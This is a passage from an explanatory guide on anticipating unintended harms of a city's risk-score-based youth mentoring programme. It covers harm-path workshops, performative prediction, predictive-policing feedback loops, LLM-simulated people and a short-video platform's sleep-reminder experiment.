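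CONSEQUENT also lists eight mechanisms that can produce these consequences:

- processes in the body, such as stress or addiction
- changes in behaviour, including evasion and misuse
- changes in how people see themselves, others or a risk
- the options open to people, given their rules, skills and resources
- the places and dangers people are exposed to
- social norms and relationships
- prices and incentives
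- the way other parts of a system adjust

Stratil and colleagues suggest going through both lists, then asking which groups the intervention might affect differently, reading about similar interventions, and consulting those affected, including opponents. The team should repeat these steps as its understanding changes.

The framework does not count opportunity cost as a consequence, because estimating it requires assumptions about what would have happened without the intervention. The city should count it, because the money for mentoring may come from closing the youth clubs.

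### Six harm paths for the city

A phrase such as "stigma" or "gaming" is too vague to investigate. A harm path says who does what, in response to what, and who gets hurt. It should also name the earliest sign that somebody could see, because exclusions take up to a year to show up and neighbourhood counts are noisy. The city's team arrives at these six:

| Harm path | How it could happen | Earliest visible sign |
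|---|---|---|
| Trouble spreads in the groups | Teenagers who had never met become friends and start to skip school together | Members of one group miss the same lessons |
| Teachers become suspicious | Teachers learn who is on the list and punish behaviour they would overlook in others | Detentions rise for mentored pupils, but only from teachers who know about the list |
| Mentoring replaces lessons | Mentors have places to fill, so schools send pupils during the day and families feel unable to refuse | Sessions during school hours, and hardly any refusals |
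| Schools withdraw their own help | A head teacher sees that the city now pays for mentoring and cuts counselling for everyone | Fewer counselling hours in next term's timetable |
| Exclusions go off the record | Head teachers ask parents to keep children at home | Unexplained absences rise while recorded exclusions fall |
| Extra notes raise risk scores | Mentors write notes that nobody writes about other pupils, and next year's model treats them as signs of trouble | Mentored pupils' files grow faster than those of classmates who behave similarly |

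The first path comes from comparison with earlier programmes, and the third from the English projects that recruited through schools. A caseworker suggested the fourth, having seen a counsellor lose her job after a previous city scheme. Estimating how much the extra notes would distort the scores requires a model of the whole loop.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Three members of a group may miss the same lesson because they all have flu, so a sign should prompt somebody to ask a question. Each sign also needs a baseline, so the city has to start collecting records of timetables, absences and detentions this term.

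### Pre-mortems and workshops with affected people

In a *pre-mortem*, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The facilitator might tell the city's staff: "It is July next year, and the council has shut the programme down because it hurt people. What happened?" Everyone writes down reasons alone for five minutes. They then read the reasons out one at a time, and nobody argues until the list is complete. A junior caseworker may find it easier to explain an imagined failure at her director's request than to tell the director that the plan is flawed.

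Writing alone also helps with two problems in ordinary brainstorming. People have to wait while others speak, and they hold back ideas for fear of being judged. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions both problems and describes two other methods that suit a workshop. In a *Futures Wheel*, participants write a change in the middle of a sheet and keep asking what happens next, which produces rings of first-, second- and third-order consequences. A group might go from "the city mentors 1,000 teenagers" to "schools rely on it", then "schools cut counselling", then "a boy who isn't on the list has nobody to talk to". In *Empathy Mapping*, participants choose one person and fill in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

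Officials should ask teenagers about possible harms instead of relying on their own guesses. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) gives another account of the workshop with 14 policymakers and evaluators. Participants observed that policymakers are often outsiders to the situations they try to change and seldom draw on the views of people who use a service. The city should hold separate sessions for teenagers, parents and teachers, since a girl is unlikely to describe how her teacher treats her while he is listening. It should pay people for their time and include families who turned down or left earlier schemes. It should also invite a mixture of teenagers, because a workshop only for those with high risk scores would repeat the labelling and grouping it is supposed to examine.

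### What language models add to the list

Several tools use language models to suggest harms or find past examples. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) takes a description of a planned AI system and generates possible harms for each group of people involved. *Farsight* (2024) helps people who build applications on language models by finding reports of past incidents that resemble their prompt and drawing an editable tree of uses, people and harms. *BLIP* (2024) catalogues harms that technologies have already caused. It helped computer scientists consider more harms, and more varied ones, than they did from memory or an online search. In a second study, with only six researchers, each found several harms that applied to their own projects, in under 15 minutes on average.

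The newer tool *ECHO* (2025) combines each affected group with each type of AI bias in a short scenario, then asks people and models to judge the harm. This is systematic, but because every scenario starts from a biased system, it is unlikely to uncover harms that arise without bias, such as two boys meeting in a mentoring group and starting to skip school. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match those of a new product.

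A list of possible harms is no use if developers ignore it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed data scientists at one organisation mostly skipping or dismissing its harm-assessment forms. They then had a language model write surprising stories about each practitioner's own kind of product. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the only employee who needs it. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. The city's data team might likewise give more attention to a story about one girl and her form teacher than to the heading "stigma".

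Govers and colleagues tested AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams considered a chatbot companion, and others a system for allocating donor kidneys. With AI help, the teams listed 96 risks of the chatbot and 46 of the kidney system, compared with 80 and 42 without it. Experts rated the AI-assisted chatbot risks as more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted risks were somewhat more specific to that use but otherwise no better. The risks people came up with on their own tended to concern whole systems and long periods, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or could not do.

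Two details should worry anyone who plans to use such a tool. One participant said that, when time was short, team members became "less critical of what the tool said". Teams that had AI help with the chatbot also ended up less anxious about it, more confident, and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Some of that confidence may be justified, because these teams also found more remedies, but a team can feel reassured by a list that misses the worst harm.

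Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to find less obvious risks by having language models play different stakeholders. Each simulated stakeholder names others whom the system affects, and they pass risks to one another through a network. Together, the tools under comparison matched only 44% of the 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed for a companion chatbot.

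The lists were more useful as a starting point for people. Forty young chatbot users, in 11 teams, built Futures Wheels. The six teams that started from the simulated stakeholders' risks produced an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the five that started from the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the entire gap came from second- and third-order ones, which are the hardest to think of from scratch. With only 11 teams, the size of the gap is uncertain, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues warn organisations not to present simulated views to auditors or regulators as evidence from real people.

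These experiments measure how many harms people list and how convincing the harms sound, but they do not follow a product to see which harms happen. In the *Farsight* study, for example, seven raters scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity. All had experience in responsible AI and four had helped create the tool, but none was included as an expert in the field where the system would be used or as someone it might affect. Better models may close some of the gap in quality, but somebody local will still have to tell them that one mentoring group meets next to a park where older boys sell cannabis. The city should therefore write its own list first, then use a model to look for missing harms.

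### Ranking the harms

Many organisations score each harm's severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply the two. This gives a remote chance of a catastrophe (5 × 1) the same score as a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5), and it leaves out who suffers and whether the damage can be repaired. It is better to keep four judgements separate: how bad the harm is for one person, how likely it is, whether it can be undone, and who bears it.

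How soon the city has to act depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Extra notes will almost certainly distort next year's scores, but that is easy to repair if every note is labelled as a mentor's. The city cannot end friendships by closing the programme, and the harm may be permanent by the time it shows up in absences. This path therefore needs attention before launch, even if the team thinks it less likely.

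Who bears the harm matters because some people are exposed to a risk without any prospect of gain. If a school cuts its counselling, the pupils who lose out include many who were never offered a mentor. Participants in the workshop that Oliver and colleagues describe noted that the most disenfranchised people are often harmed the most. A moderate harm to them may deserve to rank above a larger harm to people who agreed to the risk and stand to benefit.

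Likelihood is the weakest of the four judgements, so the team should record its reasons. A colleague can challenge "Fairly likely, because earlier programmes that grouped teenagers by risk had this effect", but not a bare "4". A vote is a poor way to rank the list. When Zhou and colleagues gave priority to risks from the best-connected simulated stakeholders, familiar risks such as data leaks ranked highest. Giving priority to stakeholders who linked otherwise separate groups brought up more novel risks. In a city workshop, a vote could favour data leaks, which everybody will have heard of, over a problem that only two parents may know about, such as the mentoring groups being about to take over the younger children's sports hall.

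There is no neutral formula for the final order. Stratil and colleagues leave the weighing of harms and benefits out of their framework because it involves value judgements, so councillors should make these openly. In this case they decide as follows:

- No mentoring takes place during lessons.
- Schools that take part must keep their counselling hours.
- Only staff who need the list may see it.
- Mentors label their notes, and the city tracks unexplained absences alongside exclusions.
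- The groups go ahead, because the city cannot afford individual mentors for 1,000 teenagers, but every session has a planned activity. Any trial must measure whether trouble spreads among the members and their friends.

### Are such lists endless or obvious?

A sceptic could object that a team can always imagine one more harm, and that the important ones are obvious anyway. Oliver and colleagues brought together experts who disagreed about whether anyone can predict unintended effects. Some warned that trying to list them all creates an "illusion of control".

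The list doesn't have to be complete to be useful, and it needs a stopping point. The city can drop an entry if nobody can describe the steps that would lead to the harm, or if the entry would change neither the design nor what the city measures. It can also roughly estimate how many harms it has missed, using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two teams work separately and each lists 20 harm paths, eight of which appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's harms. If it has also found 40% of all possible harms, its 20 imply a total of 50. Together the teams have listed 32, so about 18 are missing. The true figure is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious harms.

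Even a harm that researchers know well can be missing from a programme's plans. In 1999, *When interventions harm*, by Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin, described how grouping troubled teenagers can make their behaviour worse. The Young People's Development Programme began five years later, and its evaluators still had no hypothesis about that harm.

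## Modelling how people and data will respond

The city has identified six harm paths but doesn't know how large each harm would be. A rough calculation before launch can help. For each path, the team writes down who reacts to what, guesses how strong the reaction is, and works out what happens if it repeats every year. Even with guesses, the team may find that a harm stays trivial across the whole plausible range of reaction strengths, or that a reaction too weak to notice could cancel the programme's benefit.

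### Predictions that change what they predict

Consider the path on which teachers become suspicious of pupils on the list. Machine learning normally assumes that the data a model meets in use will resemble the data it learned from, and teachers who react to its predictions break that assumption. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their framework rests on four ideas:

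- *Induced distribution*, D(θ). The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, which the developer fixes by training it. D(θ) is the mix of characteristics and outcomes found among people once an organisation acts on a model with those settings.
- *Performative risk*, PR(θ). This is the model's average error on the data that it helps to create. In symbols, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), where Z is one person's record and ℓ, the loss, measures how wrong the model is about that person. ("Risk" here means expected error and has nothing to do with the risk of exclusion.)
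- *Retraining*. The developer fits each new model to the data that arose under the old one. The new settings are those that minimise E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ_old).
- *Stable point*. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because no other model would fit the data it induces any better.

Suppose schools would exclude 10% of a group of teenagers if no risk score existed. But teachers see the scores and punish high scorers for things they would overlook in others, so the true risk of exclusion is 10% plus half the predicted risk. The city starts with a model that predicts zero, and schools exclude 10%. It retrains the model, which now predicts 10%, and the exclusion rate rises to 15%. The next model predicts 15%, the one after that 17.5%, and the predictions eventually settle at 20%.

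At that point the model is perfectly *calibrated*, because it predicts 20% and schools exclude 20%. Half of those exclusions happen only because of the prediction. An accuracy test cannot reveal this, because it compares predictions with outcomes, which match.

The same figures could also come from a city where the score does good. Suppose that schools there would exclude 30% without a score, and that each point of predicted risk brings enough extra help to take half a point off:

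| | Score makes teachers suspicious | Score brings help |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% plus half the predicted risk | 30% minus half the predicted risk |
| Predictions as the city retrains from zero | 10%, 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% … | 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% … |
| Stable prediction | 20% | 20% |
| Exclusion rate at that point | 20% | 20% |
| Exclusion rate without a score | 10% | 30% |

One score has doubled exclusions and the other has cut them by a third, yet an analyst who saw only the final predictions and outcomes could not tell which was which. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, call these patterns *self-fulfilling* and *self-negating* loops. Their medical examples are a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, and a forecast of readmission that prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of hospital. To find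 out which kind of loop it has, the city needs the figures in the bottom row of the table, so it has to observe similar teenagers whose teachers see no score.

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε (epsilon), the sensitivity of the data, is the most the induced distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's settings. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. If the city measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, β and γ both equal 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a one-point change in the prediction moves the true risk by less than one point. In the city's example, the true risk moves by half a point, so the gap to 20% halves with each retraining.

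If people react more strongly than that, the predictions may never settle. In a case adapted from one of the paper's toy examples, a city helps a group only when its predicted risk of school exclusion is at least 50%. The help always works, and schools exclude everyone in the group who doesn't get it. If the model predicts 100%, the city helps, nobody is excluded, and the next model predicts 0%. The city then stops helping, schools exclude everyone in the group, and the model after that predicts 100% again.

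A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In the suspicious-teacher example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.16. A model that predicted zero for everybody would have an error of only 0.10, because teachers would leave those pupils alone and fewer of them would be excluded, which is the outcome that is hard to predict. But a model with low performative risk can still do a lot of harm. If a model predicted certain exclusion for every pupil, and thereby caused it, its error would be zero.

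Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in a simplified medical setting, a model that is well calibrated both on historical data and after launch is useless for decisions, because using it changed nobody's outcomes. This should worry anyone who advertises a model's steady calibration. When a model does change outcomes, its calibration is slightly off at first. In the suspicious-teacher example, the predicted exclusion rate is 10% and the actual rate is 15%. Retraining then removes this gap, which was the only trace of the harm. The city should therefore keep the predictions and outcomes for every version of its model, starting with records from before launch. A gap would still need investigating, because a strict new head teacher could also cause one.

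The framework also assumes that the same model always induces the same data, however long it has been in use. This assumption doesn't hold for reputations. If the city switched off its score, teachers would still remember who had scored high, so the exclusion rate would not drop back to 10% the following week.

### Records that grow because somebody is looking

The city's records are another possible source of harm. Mentors write notes about teenagers, and next year's model treats those notes as signs of trouble. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback loop most closely in policing.

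Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance past records show 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. The police send every patrol to the district with the higher figure and record 10 incidents a week there. After ten weeks, the records show 111 incidents and 10. The first district now appears to have about eleven times as much crime as the second, and further patrols cannot correct the mistake because none of them go to the second district.

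Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show that the problem persists under a more sensible rule. In their model, an officer chooses a district at random each day, with probability proportional to its past records. They represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Drawing a red ball sends the officer to the red district, and if the officer finds a crime there, another red ball goes into the urn. When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting records. Starting from 11 red balls and 10 black, the red district's long-run share of patrols could easily be anything from about a third to almost three quarters. If the districts differ even slightly, with visits finding crime 11% of the time in one and 10% in the other, the officer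 ends up going to the district with more crime every day.

The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, dividing patrols between the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the top district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation its share reached 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

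Their correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find, and a larger share where patrols go more often. Suppose the police spend 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and find one incident a day in both, so the raw records show 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Dropping 90% of the first district's incidents and 10% of the second's leaves nine in each, which is right for two equal districts. A police force can do this by filtering the data that go into the prediction software, without changing the software itself. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the proper split, while the uncorrected ones varied widely from run to run.

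The correction requires patrols to visit both districts at least occasionally. If every patrol went to one district, the rule would discard all the new records and the police would learn nothing about either place. The correction also relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search more people in one district, dropping records in proportion to patrol days will not remove the resulting bias.

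The city can make a similar adjustment by dividing the number of notes about each pupil by the number of adults writing them. Suppose two pupils behave identically and each has two teachers, but one also has a mentor. If every adult writes four notes a year, the mentored pupil's file gains 12 notes and his classmate's gains eight, but both average four per adult. The adjustment is possible because the city has already decided that mentors must label their notes. But a mentor may hear about cannabis or a violent stepfather when a teacher wouldn't, so the mentored pupil's notes could look worse even after the adjustment. Leaving mentors' notes out of the model is simpler and probably safer.

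Loops of this kind have affected individuals as well as districts. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which ranked people higher the more contact they had with the police, and so directed the police towards them again. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, who had no criminal record, was on the list because he had been injured in a drive-by shooting. Immigration agents later tackled and detained him in his own home.

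### Gaming, and fairness rules that backfire

People who know how a system works may change their behaviour to get the decision they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game in which an institution publishes its rule and each applicant then decides whether changing their details is worth it. In its example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents can then buy books to get their child admitted, even if nobody reads them.

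The institution can allow for this in advance. Suppose the school wants homes with at least 100 books, and any family will buy up to 40 more to secure a place. A cut-off of 100 would admit families that started with 60, so the school sets it at 140. Hardt and colleagues' main result is that when costs have a simple structure, as with the price of extra books, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible against applicants who game the rule. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

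Accuracy here costs applicants money. A family that already owned 100 books now has to buy 40 more, and a poorer family with 110 that can afford only 20 more misses out. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several papers that found that rules designed to resist gaming can increase the burden on the people being judged and make outcomes less fair.

The theory also assumes that when people change their details, the underlying truth stays the same, as with unread books. The city should check that assumption for each input to its model. It holds when a head teacher changes only the data by sending a boy home without recording it, but not when a girl starts attending lessons to lower her score. The city has no reason to prevent the girl's response.

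Fairness rules can also have unexpected effects. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) consider a bank that lends to two groups, one of them disadvantaged. Borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The average change in a group's score is Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x), where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those who borrow.

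Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and a default takes away 100. If 100 people in the disadvantaged group borrow and 80 repay, the group gains 2,000 points in total. Now suppose a rule requires lenders to lend to the same share of both groups, which brings in another 100 borrowers from the disadvantaged group. If only half of them repay, they lose 2,500 points in total, and the group ends up 500 points worse off than if nobody had lent to it.

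Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that requiring equal lending rates across groups can raise, preserve or lower the average credit score of the group the rule is meant to protect. The same is true of a rule that equalises lending rates among people who would repay. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average, but it may refuse many people who would have gained from a loan. Fairness rules do harm in fewer situations if the bank has been underestimating how many people in the group would repay, which is often why people propose such rules.

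A quota of 25 mentoring places per neighbourhood could have the same problem. In a quiet neighbourhood, perhaps only ten teenagers would benefit. Mentoring would cut each one's risk of exclusion by six percentage points. The other 15 places would go to teenagers who were doing fine, and the reputation they got from the programme would raise their risk by five points. On average, mentoring there would prevent 0.6 exclusions and cause 0.75.

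### Simulations with written rules

Some harm paths depend on who knows whom. The city worries that trouble will spread from the mentoring groups to members' friends, and it can start with a calculation on paper. Suppose the 1,000 mentored teenagers each have four close friends outside the programme, or 4,000 in total. Mentoring might prevent 50 exclusions, and under the principle table it must cause fewer than half as many among other teenagers. The programme therefore reaches its limit at 25 extra exclusions, which would raise the friends' risk from 5% to just over 5.6%. In an average neighbourhood, that is about 0.6 extra exclusions a year among 100 friends, too few for teachers to notice.

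This leaves out friends of friends. Suppose ten friends start to skip lessons, and each person who starts draws in 0.5 others on average. Those ten draw in five, who draw in two or three more, and the total approaches 20. If each draws in 0.8 others, the total approaches 50. At one or more, truancy keeps spreading until no teenagers who might join in are left. A fairly small difference in this number, which nobody has measured, can therefore turn a minor problem into a very serious one.

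An *agent-based model* handles such paths in more detail. The team creates a simulated teenager for each real one, gives each one friends, classes and teachers, and writes rules for how they behave. One rule might double a pupil's chance of skipping a lesson if two friends skipped the last one. The team then runs the model many times with different numbers to see which ones affect the results. Because the rules are explicit, a councillor or a teacher can read them and object. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) describes this as the method's main advantage.

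Modelling can also reveal effects that few people would have guessed. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed its users' interests. Some randomness in people's choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. A developer who thought only about accuracy would have made the narrowing worse.

### Simulated people run by language models

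Written rules are a crude way to model people, so researchers can instead use a language model to simulate each person. They give the model a short biography and a situation, and ask what this person does next. Several recent studies have used such agents to test ways of improving social media.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 simulated users, whose biographies came from a survey of American voters. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Without any intervention, about 92% of follows stayed within the user's own political camp, and a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers. The researchers then tried six remedies in a deliberately extreme form:

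| Remedy | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Show posts in order of time | Attention spread far more evenly, but users with extreme views gained relatively more influence |
| Show fewer heavily reposted posts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly more follows across party lines and less advantage for extreme users, but attention became more concentrated |
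| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change, though users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

An anticipation exercise should find side effects like those in the first and fourth rows. A platform that measured only how evenly attention was spread would have called chronological order a success. Larooij and Törnberg's broader suggestion that these problems arise even without recommendation algorithms is more doubtful, because half the posts in their basic feed were popular ones from strangers, included to imitate an algorithm's effect. The advantage of extreme users was also weak from the start, with a correlation of about 0.1 between extremity and number of followers. The researchers present the findings as a starting point and did not check any of the six effects against real users.

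Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, did make such a check for one intervention. They analysed 13,835 simulated users, each of whom saw 20 feeds of 40 real posts, and tested three ways to increase engagement with reliable news. With no intervention, news accounted for 1.1% of what users liked, shared, commented on or followed. Adding two news posts to each feed raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12%. Attributing two posts to celebrities raised it to 15%, and moving two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

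The simulated results were compared with a field experiment in which YouTube users received more news recommendations. News's share of recommendations rose by about 12 percentage points and its share of viewing rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point of extra exposure. The simulated figures were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. This is encouraging, although the simulation measured clicks on one platform and the experiment measured viewing on another.

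The most striking result, the jump to 40.8%, has no such support and may be partly an artefact. Even without an intervention, 70% of the simulated users' actions concerned the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues warn about this. They also left out the 1,165 simulated users who never reacted, and real platforms have many people like that.

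### How well simulated people predict real ones

The strongest evidence for simulated people comes from survey experiments, where participants read something and then answer questions. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had the language model GPT-4 play the participants and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects on a slightly different set of experiments, with predictions at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

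Predictions can correlate perfectly with real effects even if every prediction is three times too big, because a correlation shows only whether larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, some of which people made in groups. The simulations reproduced the direction of the effects in all three experiments but could misjudge their size. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments are worth testing on people.

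The city needs to know the size of the effects as well as their direction. It may already suspect that mentoring helps members and harms some of their friends, but whether it should go ahead depends on if the harm is 10 exclusions or 60. A simulation that gets both directions right could still lead the city to the wrong decision if its estimate of the harm is too far off.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that how closely simulated answers resembled human ones was a poor guide to how accurately the simulation estimated a treatment's effect. Their tests included experiments that covered up to 27 countries. Choosing models and prompts for realism sometimes made the estimates worse. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred what people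 would do from what they think. Exclusions result from behaviour, so the larger mismatch applies to the city.

Simulated people also vary in the wrong ways. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that they exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) report that simulated people drift towards an average personality and mostly vary less than real populations. A simulation of the mentoring groups could therefore make boys from a poor estate too similar to each other and too different from everyone else. It might also lack the one unusually daring boy whom the others copy, even though the spread of trouble may depend on him. The city also cannot rely on a simulated copy of each teenager, built from their file, to predict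 what they would do. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which such "digital twins" failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

Much of the field has relied on weak checks. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), 22 of 35 simulations in one review used believability as their main test, meaning that a person or another language model judged whether the behaviour looked right. The paper notes that validating the agents is different from validating the simulation. Simulated pupils might talk exactly like 14-year-olds even though the simulation is badly wrong about how many friends they have or how often they meet. Results can also depend on technical choices unrelated to the research question. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness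 Audits* (2026) proposes varying such choices on purpose. In its example, 100 agents discuss AI regulation while the researchers change settings such as how many posts each agent sees, how much it remembers and how often it acts. A finding that disappears when agents remember three rounds instead of two can't be treated as evidence about people.

Better models may reduce some of these errors. Both social media studies ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But a newer model's output still has to be compared with human behaviour in the same kind of situation before anyone relies on it.

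### What the city can use a simulation for

A simulation is good for finding ways a recommendation could have unintended effects. If simulated teachers who see the list begin to seat mentored pupils apart, the team can ask real teachers whether they would do the same. A simulation can also help the city choose what to measure. The results of the city's rule-based model depend mostly on how many others each new truant draws in and how strongly teachers react to the list. Nobody knows either number, so the city should record which pupils miss lessons together and compare detentions given by teachers who know about the list with those given by teachers who don't. The model can also show roughly how many neighbourhoods a trial would need to detect a rise from 5% to 5.6% among friends.

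A simulation cannot establish on its own that a harm will happen, how large it will be, or that the programme is safe. Mistaking its results for proof of safety would do the most damage. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the choice of parameters can rule out unforeseen results from the start. If no rule in the model lets a head teacher cut counselling, no simulated head teacher will do so, and even a thousand runs without cuts are no evidence that real head teachers won't make them.

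Language models are more useful when some real answers can be used to correct them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* treats simulated answers as an unreliable replacement for people and studies ways to combine them with human data. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of the families on the list will refuse mentoring. The city asks 100 of them, chosen at random, and only 25 refuse, although the model predicted 40 for this group too. The city can then lower its estimate for the remaining families by about 15 points. The corrected estimate depends mostly on the interviews, and the model helps mainly if it can predict which families are more likely to refuse.

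Li and colleagues suggest a stricter test for simulations like theirs, which is to generate the predictions before running the experiment on people, then check whether the predictions hold. The city can test its own model this way at almost no extra cost. Before its trial begins, the team should write down what the model predicts for mentored teenagers, their friends and everyone else, and give a copy to someone outside the team.

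## Running a trial that can detect effects on the whole community

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to bed earlier, and late-night use went up. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) traced what happened during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

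### The sleep-reminder experiment

The platform put a random 10% of its users in a treatment group. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips, which made them more likely to appear in the feed. The bonus stopped once the user had received one clip. An average user gets about 400 recommended videos a day, so the campaign changed at most 0.25% of that user's daily recommendations.

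During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages cover 100,000 users from each group, although only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 2% of the control group received one without any bonus. A week after the campaign, the effect on late-night use had fallen by about half, and after eight weeks it was still 3.6%. The increase in total use dropped to just under 1% and was no longer detectable after the sixth week.

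Luo and colleagues explain this as *forced exploration*. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong. The campaign showed her one, and her response provided new data. Their model also assumes that the platform changes a feed only when new evidence moves its estimate past some threshold.

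Suppose a user wants celebrity videos to make up 10% of her feed, but the system estimates 2%, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than two percentage points. Her routine clicks provide little information about her interest in celebrities, so they get a weight of 0.1. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and the feed doesn't change. If her response to the reminder gets a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 6% and the feed changes. The change lasts after the campaign because the system now shows her these videos without a bonus.

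Several results fit this explanation. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no change, and neither did time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control. The mix of recommended videos shifted for weeks, mostly towards categories that had been common in the feeds of celebrity fans. Games' share of recommendations rose by almost 4%, while books' share fell by more than 2%.

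The effect of a persuasive or novel message would probably have worn off sooner, and would not explain the new mix of videos. Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the clips worked as advertising and made people keener on celebrities and related topics. The researchers therefore measured separately what the system recommended and how often users watched it. Recommendations shifted towards celebrity-related categories. Users also became more likely to watch what they were shown, but this happened in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. This points more to a change in the system than to a change in users' tastes. Luo and colleagues accept that the clips may also have made people fonder of the platform in general.

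The rise in late-night use is well established because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation for it is less certain. Celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games. The model also predicts the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Habit could also explain some of the results. The recommender uses the time of day, so people who had got used to staying up may have seen more games simply because they were on the platform at 3 a.m. A platform could test this by running the campaign for two groups and keeping one group's responses out of the recommender's training data. If late-night use stayed high in both groups, habit would be the better explanation.

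### What a lottery among individuals misses

The platform's experiment detected a paradoxical effect but may have underestimated it. The platform's recommender learns from all users' behaviour, so the treatment group's responses could also have changed the control group's feeds, narrowing the difference between the groups. Luo and colleagues expect this leakage to be small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, and they regard their estimates as lower bounds.

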